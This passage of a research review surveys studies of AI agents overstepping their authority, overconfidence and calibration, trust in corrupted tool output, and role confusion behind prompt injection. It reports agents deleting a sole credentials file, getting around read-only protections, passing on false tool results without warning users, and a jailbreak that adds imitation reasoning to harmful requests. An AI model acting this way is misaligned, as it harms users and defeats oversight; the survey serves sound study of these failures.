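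For everyday use, the data don't support Zhang, Li and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. The benchmark's tasks come from cases that somebody found troubling enough to document, and each one puts the agent under pressure with a forbidden action available. Most everyday requests probably give an agent less reason to overstep. The benchmark could also miss some overreach, since the judge looked only for the actions listed in each contract and the runs had a five-minute deadline.

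Zhang, Li and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The agent overreached at least once in 24.3 percent of these sets of three runs. If every run had an independent 19.2 percent chance of overreach, the figure would have been about 47 percent. Unless the 30 tasks were much milder than the rest, this means a given agent tends to overreach on the same tasks each time, so trial runs could reveal many of the problems in advance.

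### Stating the limits

One remedy is to tell the agent what it may do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user casually asks a coding agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, deleted all five, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

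The experimenters wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block declaring what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models. Without the declaration, the share of runs with an overeager action rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent for GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

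These agents were much better at following written limits than at inferring unstated ones. If a test's prompt spells out the scope, the test measures whether the agent follows written limits. An agent that is poor at inferring limits can still score perfectly on such a test, as GLM-4.6 would have on the first version of these scenarios.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Qu, Zhang and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and they also built a larger set of 500 in which they varied the wording, the files and other features along with the stated scope. In the larger set, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4 percent of scenarios with no stated limit and 11.8 percent of those with an explicit one, a gap small enough to be chance. Varying other features doesn't by itself shrink an average effect, so stating a limit may help a great deal in some kinds of task and very little in others.

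Context can also be ambiguous. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. The three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. A read-only file may be a deliberate safeguard or just a wrong setting, and programmers often fix wrong settings without asking. When the project's instructions said not to edit such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the protection entirely, though Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

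Stating limits takes little effort, but it works only for the limits that someone thinks of. The user who wanted the folder cleaned could have protected the credentials in one sentence, but may have forgotten that the file was there.

### Does the harness make the difference?

Qu, Zhang and colleagues also found large differences between harnesses on the 500 scenarios. Depending on the model, overeager rates were 0.2 to 4.5 percent in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and 5.4 to 27.7 percent in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1 percent in OpenHands and 27.7 percent in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other harnesses, so its lower rates weren't due to doing less.

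The paper attributes OpenHands's low rates to its asking before continuing, and describes the other harnesses as more permissive. That would be good evidence for asking, but the experimenters had turned off interactive confirmation, including in OpenHands. In one published run, OpenHands deleted a folder of old database files without asking. Something else in the harness, such as its standing instructions, may explain the low rates.

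*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested five models in the same four harnesses, with 500 runs for each pairing. It recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51 percent of the 10,000 runs. Unlike in the first study, OpenHands had the highest average, at 36.2 percent, while the other three harnesses averaged between 11.2 and 16.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 42.8 percent of its OpenHands runs, though it had almost never done so in that harness in the first study.

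The scoring rule probably explains part of the reversal. The first study counted only specific forbidden actions. *SNARE* also counted any file the agent added or removed without being asked, including changes the user would have accepted. A harness that leaves working files behind would score badly under that rule even if it did nothing a user would mind.

The 19.51 percent is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2 percent, but the two figures measure different things. *SNARE* reports an elicitation rate, which is how often its method could provoke overreach. Its software learned which kinds of scenario provoked overreach and ran more of them. It also added pressure to the prompts, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes". Another addition was "Feel free to clean up anything else", which arguably widens the agent's scope.

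In *SNARE*, the choice of harness explained 56 percent of the variation that the analysis could account for, compared with 21 percent for the model. The rest came from particular combinations of the two. In AuthorizationBench, the three harnesses differed little, averaging between 18.1 and 19.7 percent. Harnesses can change how often an agent oversteps, but these studies don't show which harness is safest, or that asking before continuing makes one safer.

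### The cost of asking

An agent could avoid most overreach by checking every step with its principal, but it would then save the principal little work. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists an unattended agent stopping partway through a long task among the problems developers may need to fix. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't want it to stop at midnight to ask about a file name.

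*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask a question only when the answer is likely to reduce its uncertainty and improve what it does next. Suppose that going ahead has a probability q of being wrong, that the mistake would do harm c, and that a question would place a burden k on the principal's time and attention. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when qc > k.

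In the inbox example, suppose each interruption costs the owner $2. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of wrongly archiving each newsletter, and each mistake costs 10 cents, asking about all 200 newsletters would cost $400 to save an expected 20 cents. If the agent is 95 percent sure that the owner wants to accept a $5,000 contract, the expected loss from going ahead without asking is $250, so asking is worth the $2. The rule depends on the agent's estimate of q, so an overconfident agent will ask too rarely.

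Asking more questions doesn't always improve an agent's work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied coding agents that asked a simulated user questions before starting. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because the extra answers added irrelevant or unusable information to the context.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to an incomplete request into asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption suits a draft or a research report, since the reader can correct it later. It's less useful when the agent sends an email, because the owner may learn of the assumption only after the recipient has read the message.

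### When agents ask

Agents differ greatly in how often they ask users for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and simulated office tasks with important details missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 did ask, its first question came on average 43 percent of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 percent of the way through, by which point an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

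The newer models in AuthorizationBench also varied in how often they consulted the principal before finishing. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3 percent. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent doesn't need to ask about every missing detail. In the office tasks, some missing details would make the agent fail or produce something the user didn't want, but others made no difference to the result.

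Agents aren't very good at telling which missing facts matter to a task. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, and withheld some of the facts. Some of the withheld facts would change the best plan, while others were worded similarly but wouldn't affect it. The agents uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't. With information missing, their first plans were unworkable on 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts from the start.

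The same study found that people are less helpful than the simulated users that many experiments rely on. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of a simulated user's replies. In AuthorizationBench, the simulated principal always knew the limits and had instructions to refuse anything outside them. A busy person might approve an out-of-scope proposal without reading it closely, so asking for approval may protect real users less than the benchmark suggests.

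Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method treats when to ask and how to ask as separate skills, each with its own reward. The reward for when to ask depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and the reward for how to ask is higher when the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable.

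## Overconfidence in judging the task and the tools

An agent that asks only when a mistake looks likely and serious has to estimate how likely the mistake is. Schneier and Raghavan attribute models' overconfidence to how developers train them. Experiments on coding agents also find overconfidence, at least in models from 2025, but its cause is less certain. Agents can also trust a tool too much, even when their own reasoning contains a better answer.

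### Calibration

A calibrated agent completes about 70 percent of the tasks it gave a 70 percent chance of success. Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's average estimate exceeds its success rate. An agent that expects to complete 77 percent of its tasks but completes 22 percent is overconfident by 55 percentage points.

An agent's estimates of its chance of success can be well calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks. An agent that completes half its tasks and always gives itself a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every task the same estimate. The ability to separate likely successes from likely failures is called discrimination. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random estimates score 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

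### Does training reward guessing?

The best-known explanation of overconfident answers comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. On such an exam, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. In one example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

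The fuller version of the argument appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out those missing from its training data. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data can be used to estimate how much is missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should give a wrong date at least about 20 percent of the time, even if the data contains no errors.

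A more general theorem relates writing answers to recognising them:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities would mislabel a statement as valid or invalid, when half the statements are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364, and a model that can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones will often write a wrong one.

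Later training removes many of these errors, but developers choose between models partly by benchmark scores, and most popular benchmarks mark "I don't know" as wrong. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

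Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model the size of the penalty. If a correct answer earns one point, a blank earns none and an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when p > L/(1 + L), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. A penalty of one point gives a threshold of 50 percent, and a penalty of three gives 75 percent.

Training experiments provide some support for the incentive account. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This result makes incentives a good place to intervene, but it doesn't establish that they caused the problem.

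Other researchers give incentives a smaller role. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that incentives amplify a baseline error rate from imperfect data and limits on what any model can compute. It also lists training on human judgments as a cause, since people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. This proof is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' result because the two define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer, which would seem to include "I don't know", whereas Kalai and colleagues count an admission of ignorance as valid.

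The exam analogy explains why a model would answer when it is unsure, but it is incomplete for agents, because a student who guesses can still know that the guess is probably wrong. A model that had only learned to guess strategically should stop once it is told that errors are heavily penalized. Kalai and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty for errors rose, but under scoring equivalent to penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Either the habit of guessing persists despite instructions, or the models overestimate their chances of being right.

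### From an estimate to an action

Suppose that a successful action is worth B to the principal, a failed one costs L, and stopping to ask is worth nothing either way. If p is the probability of success, the agent should act when

pB > (1 − p)L,

which is the same as p > L/(B + L). With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 2, the agent needs a success rate above two thirds. At an estimated 77 percent, acting looks worth 0.77 × 1 − 0.23 × 2 = +0.31. If the true chance is 22 percent, acting is worth 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 2 = −1.34.

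Whether the inflated estimate changes the decision depends on how the loss from failure compares with the benefit of success. With a benefit of 1 and a true 22 percent chance of success, acting is worthwhile only if the loss is below 0.28. With an estimate of 77 percent, acting appears worthwhile for any loss up to 3.35. If the loss is between those two figures, the agent acts when it should ask. Outside that range, the inflated estimate doesn't change the decision.

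Models seem to decide roughly this way. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. The experimenters chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract or refusing them all would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract. Before each decision, the model gave its probability of success.

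The models accepted contracts quite consistently when their estimates were above some threshold, and their choices fitted a cautious attempt to maximise profit. But their estimates were too high, which made their choices worse than they could have been. This suggests that better estimates alone would improve an agent's decisions.

Each model received the results of its earlier contracts, along with instructions that described a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. No model's average estimate of its chance of success fell to 50 percent, however often it had failed. The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at predicting which ones they could complete. Barkan and colleagues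 had to switch off the models' reasoning for this test, because a model allowed to reason could have solved the task before estimating its chances. Models that can reason first might learn more from failure.

Agents can also act on assumptions without stating a probability. In the simulated office and shopping tasks that Li and colleagues built, the most common serious failure was to assume that the software started out empty. In one illustration, a shopping cart already contained a banana from an earlier session. The agent could have viewed the cart with one tool call, but it added what the user wanted and checked out without looking, so the user paid for the banana too. Li and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they didn't ask the agents how sure they were that the cart was empty, and the agents may not have considered the question.

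### Estimates before, during and after a task

The figures of 77 and 22 percent come from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave coding agents 100 hard software tasks, which required changes to four files on average. For each run, an agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the code and the request. Partway through, it judged the progress so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, either in the usual way or with instructions to look for bugs first. The average estimates, in percent, were:

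| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Afterwards, ordinary review | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Afterwards, looking for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| **Actual success rate** | **35** | **22** | **27** |

An ordinary review of the finished work was no better at separating successes from failures than a judgment based only on the request, and may have been worse. The review's AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the task. With only 100 tasks, those differences are small enough to be chance, but all three models scored lower in the review.

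Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45 percent beforehand, because the agent would have to know an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw tidy code, judged that the "logic seems sound" and raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the change failed.

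The experimenters let the reviewers only read the code, because running tests would have given away the answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about reviews that include testing. Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents usually notice their mistakes when tests fail. An email agent has no such tests, so its situation is closer to that of these reviewers.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs produced the best calibration of the methods used before or after the task. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 percent chance of working because it resembled the code around it. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25 percent chance. The fix failed. Reviews that looked for bugs cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary reviews.

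Some of the improvement came from lower estimates overall. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount on good and bad work (11 and 12 points). An operator with a record of past results could correct a constant bias without the instruction, and when Kaddour and colleagues made this correction to the ordinary reviews, GPT's calibration error almost disappeared. However, the corrected estimates would still be a poor guide to which work had failed. Most would be near 35 percent, so an agent that asked whenever the chance of success was below two-thirds would ask about nearly everything. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on failed work than on successful work, which is more useful, but the difference could be due to chance.

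The estimates made during the task fell as the work went on, and for GPT and Claude some of them were more accurate than the bug-hunting reviewers' estimates. Claude's average fell past the true success rate and finished 10 points below it. But the estimates fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so an operator who stopped runs whenever the estimate dropped would stop many that would have succeeded.

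Asking a different model for a second opinion wouldn't have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

### Long tasks and more capable models

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 easier software tasks, with up to 70 calls for each. All the models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became less so in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts. For example, Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to consider signs of confusion, which could have lowered its estimates. An operator can't assume that confidence will change in the same direction under a new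 prompt.

The Sonnet models' ability to tell success from failure improved early in the task and then declined. Their estimates of success rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but the estimates for tasks they would fail slowly caught up. An agent's growing confidence late in a long run may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the run is going well.

More capable models weren't reliably better at judging their chances of success. On 1,140 short programming tasks, overconfidence declined from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend among GPT or Llama models. On the longer tasks, GPT-4o was the weakest model tested and the only one that became much less overconfident as it worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

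### False results from tools

An agent also has to judge whether to believe what its tools return, since a search engine can summarise a page wrongly and a program can contain a bug. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output of three tools and measured how often 14 models passed the false content on to the user, which they call the adoption rate. The errors were false information with no instructions to the agent, unlike many of the tool results that attackers plant.

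For web search, the experimenters used 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to contain a false answer. When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, agents adopted it 68.0 percent of the time. They adopted invented names and unlikely numbers 36.9 percent of the time. Even when the answer belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, agents repeated it 12.6 percent of the time.

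The other two tools also misled agents, though less often. One was a second language model that summarised documents, and agents adopted 40.1 percent of the false claims that replaced main points in its summaries. The other ran code for arithmetic problems, and agents adopted 35.5 percent of its wrong results when the error was moderate. In this test, a moderately wrong result was between half and twice the correct size, sometimes with the wrong sign.

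Yang, Song and colleagues looked separately at questions the model had answered correctly without any tool, because trusting a search engine is often sensible when a model's own knowledge goes out of date. On those questions, agents still gave the false answer 56.4 percent of the time for search, 26.8 percent for summaries and 33.5 percent for code. Outdated knowledge can't explain all of these errors. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing the altered results.

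Still, the search figure probably overstates how unreasonable the agents were. Each question had one fixed false answer, so an agent that searched again could find the same error repeated. A careful person who found several pages that agreed might also doubt their own memory, though the study didn't test people. The arithmetic results are harder to excuse. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1 percent of the problems without a tool, but when the tool returned a wrong number for a problem the model could solve, the model adopted that number 49.1 percent of the time.

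In many of these runs, the right answer had already appeared in the agent's reasoning. Yang, Song and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where the smaller model adopted a false result, its reasoning contained a mention of a conflict 87.9 percent of the time and the correct value 73.0 percent of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0 and 64.2 percent. The models may not have settled on the correct value when they mentioned it, but they had produced the evidence they needed to doubt the tool.

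Users rarely learned of those doubts. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2 percent of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse. Without Muse, the figure was 1.5 percent. A person reading the final answers would have had almost no way to tell which runs had a conflict.

In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2 percent of wrong arithmetic results that came from their own tool call, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output in a message. For search, the two rates were nearly equal. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model could call tools, so the gap in arithmetic may not be due to trust in the tool alone.

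Simple remedies had modest effects. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption of false results from 40.2 to 30.4 percent for arithmetic and from 75.4 to 70.0 percent for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked properly. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption further for search, to 67.6 percent, but also made them reject some correct results. Labelling the false search results as having low reliability reduced adoption only to 70.3 percent. Training on pairs of answers, one that resisted a false result and one that accepted it, lowered adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points.

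The models' internal activity suggests that there is room to improve. In three open models, a simple classifier could tell from this activity, almost perfectly, whether an arithmetic result was correct or corrupted, even when the model often repeated the false number.

### Do stronger models defer more?

In *When the Tool Decides* (June 2026), Wang and Vemuri reported that more capable agents deferred more to a tool that was a trained model. The agents sorted academic papers into 40 subjects using a graph neural network, a program that had learned to classify papers from their text and the citations between them. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the tool on 60 percent of papers, compared with 97 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model and 98 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

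The agents also ignored a warning signal, a score they could request that indicated when the classifier was likely to be wrong. In 83 percent of cases the largest model made a single call, and it generally took the label without requesting the score.

However, deferring to the classifier was often the best choice these agents had. On papers whose neighbours in the citation network mostly shared their subject, the classifier was right 71 percent of the time, while the largest model, working alone, was right 42 percent of the time. The classifier also did better in the other two groups of papers. Wang and Vemuri argue that agents lost a growing amount of accuracy by deferring, partly because an agent with a different tool, which looked up the subjects of neighbouring papers, reached 81 percent in the first group. But the agent with the classifier didn't have that tool, so it could not have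 gained all of the accuracy counted as lost.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that stronger models trust their tools more. The trend comes from small models in one family, and it had levelled off by 3 billion parameters. Two models of similar size from other families, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the tool on only 53 and 60 percent of papers, which made them less accurate than the tool. Among the 14 models that Yang, Song and colleagues tested, the larger ones generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool.

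### Are the models of late 2026 better calibrated?

The best models have improved considerably on questions of fact. The AA-Omniscience benchmark adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer, so a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

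Much of the improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 gets 79 percent right, so its score of 67 implies that it answers about 12 percent wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9 percent. It still gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, GPT-5.5 had 57 percent accuracy and a score of 20, which implies wrong answers to about 86 percent of the questions it didn't get right.

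Other models decline to answer far more readily. When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer rather than declining only 4 percent of the time. The rate is 8 percent for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, so a model doesn't need to know much to decline questions it can't answer. The wide range among current models fits the view that developers can change this behaviour and have given it different priorities.

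These scores measure whether a model declines to answer a question, not how well it estimates whether 50 tool calls will achieve what the user wanted. The detailed results on agents' estimates come from older models. The newest models in the study by Barkan and colleagues were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Agents now complete many more tasks of the kind those studies used. An agent that still gave itself a 77 percent chance on the same tasks could be much less overconfident because it succeeds more often, but its overconfidence could grow again if people gave it harder tasks.

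The evidence on tools is more recent. Yang, Song and colleagues repeated part of the search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four models adopted plausible false answers about half the time, including on 33 to 40 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

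## How models confuse who is speaking

A false search result can lead an agent to repeat a falsehood, and an instruction in a web page or email can lead it to act for a stranger if the model treats the instruction as coming from its principal. Schneier and Raghavan trace such mistakes to context flattening, in which a model treats all text as a single stream, regardless of its origin, authority or purpose. Researchers have tested one form of flattening in detail, in which a model confuses who wrote a piece of text.

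### One sequence of tokens

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. When a customer types a name into a web form, a well-written program sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, and sends the name separately. The database puts the name in the gap and never runs it, so if a customer types a command to delete every record, the database stores that text as a name. Programs that paste the command and the name into one string lack this protection, and attackers have long exploited them.

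A language model receives everything in its context window as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the role labels are tokens too. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that modern chat formats mark the start and end of each message with special tokens that only the software can insert. If an email contains the characters that spell one of these markers, the software converts them into ordinary tokens. The word just after the opening marker, such as "user" or "tool", gives the role.

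The model therefore receives enough information to tell its sources apart. It could look back to the latest genuine marker and read the role that follows. Edelman and colleagues argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, needs only two layers to do this. They think much larger models fail to do it reliably because training rarely requires it. In ordinary conversations, user messages look like requests and tool results look like web pages or data, so a model can almost always infer the role from the style. This shortcut fails when somebody puts a request in a tool result.

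The design of the network doesn't help. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points to attention, the step in which each token draws information from the others. The score that decides how much token i draws from token j is

aᵢⱼ = hᵢ · hⱼ / √d,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens and d is the length of those lists. The formula has no term for where either token came from. After the first layer, hⱼ can include information picked up from the role label, so the origin isn't necessarily lost. But the model has to learn to store it there and to use it.

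### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to prioritize instructions by their source. Under this instruction hierarchy, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool results. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a procedure. Let B₀ be every possible response, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the highest. Then

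Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

The procedure settles conflicts between instructions, but a planted instruction may not conflict with any other. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an email, and the email says "forward this thread to my colleague". The agent could do both, so if it followed the procedure literally, it would forward the thread. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by using five levels and giving the lowest, which covers tool output, no authority to give instructions.

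Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a high-priority message sets a rule and a short program checks whether the response obeys it. An attacking model wrote the low-priority message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. The training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the rule. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, for instance when the instructions said a password was not confidential.

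Training raised the model's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. On an internal test with planted instructions, robustness rose from 44 to 100 percent, but on a public one it rose only from 88 to 91. The team also paid people to attack the models and refine their attempts. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained one on 11.7 percent, even though they made more attempts per task against the latter (52 on average, compared with 33). Chat quality fell slightly. The model's win rate against the older o1 dropped from 71 to 66 percent, and a score for user preference from 46 to 40.

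In tests of open models, which instructions a model followed depended heavily on its training. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions while varying their order, their real role and any written label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment". When an operator's policy was sent first as a system message, the Qwen models followed later instructions instead in most conflicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose training included the hierarchy, followed the policy in most conflicts when they acted.

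When instructions conflicted in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the operator's policy less often if it came in a genuine system message than if it came in a user message labeled as a system message. The difference appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The models almost never told the user about a conflict: at most 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

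In these experiments, the tool results were already in the transcript, so the model never chose its own tool calls in a working environment. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) criticizes an earlier test for the same limitation. An agent that has spent 40 steps on a job may weigh its instructions differently from the models in these experiments.

### Reading the role from inside the model

When an agent obeys a command in a web page, its behaviour doesn't reveal why. The model may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have registered the true source and obeyed anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring the role that a model assigns to each token internally. Their method has four steps:

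1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, labelled as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. Only the label differed between copies.
2. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the hidden state of each token, the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer.
3. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each role and turns the sums into probabilities:
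   P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ).
4. They applied the probe to real conversations, leaving out the label tokens themselves.

Because the five copies had the same words, the probe could learn only how a label changes the hidden state, not how reasoning tends to sound.

The first conversation, with the model gpt-oss-20b, was about growing tomatoes. With correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning, compared with 3 percent for the user's text and 5 percent for the assistant's answers. When Ye and colleagues removed every label, the average for the reasoning was still 83 percent. When they put the whole conversation under a user label, the probe gave the reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning and only a 2 percent probability of being user text.

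The result without labels suggests that reasoning-style text moves the hidden state in the same direction as a reasoning label does, because the probe had learned only the effect of labels. The result under the user label suggests that style outweighs the label when the two disagree. If the label had outweighed the style, the reasoning score would have fallen towards zero and the user score would have risen towards 100.

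One conversation is little evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models. They took text written by users and labelled it as tool output, which is how a planted command reaches an agent:

| Model | User score, labelled "user" | User score, labelled "tool" | Tool score, labelled "tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
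| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool label lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points, so most of the score remained. The same pattern held from the early layers to the late ones.

For system messages, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100 percent as system text, while a correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5 percent. This may help explain why models neglect the later parts of long system prompts.

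### From confusion to obedience

Models act on the conclusions of their own reasoning, so they may be unusually likely to act on text that resembles it. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding imitation reasoning to harmful requests sent to six OpenAI models. The imitation raised the compliance rate from at most 4 percent to about 60 percent. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60 and 63 percent), which suggests that the models weren't evaluating the argument.

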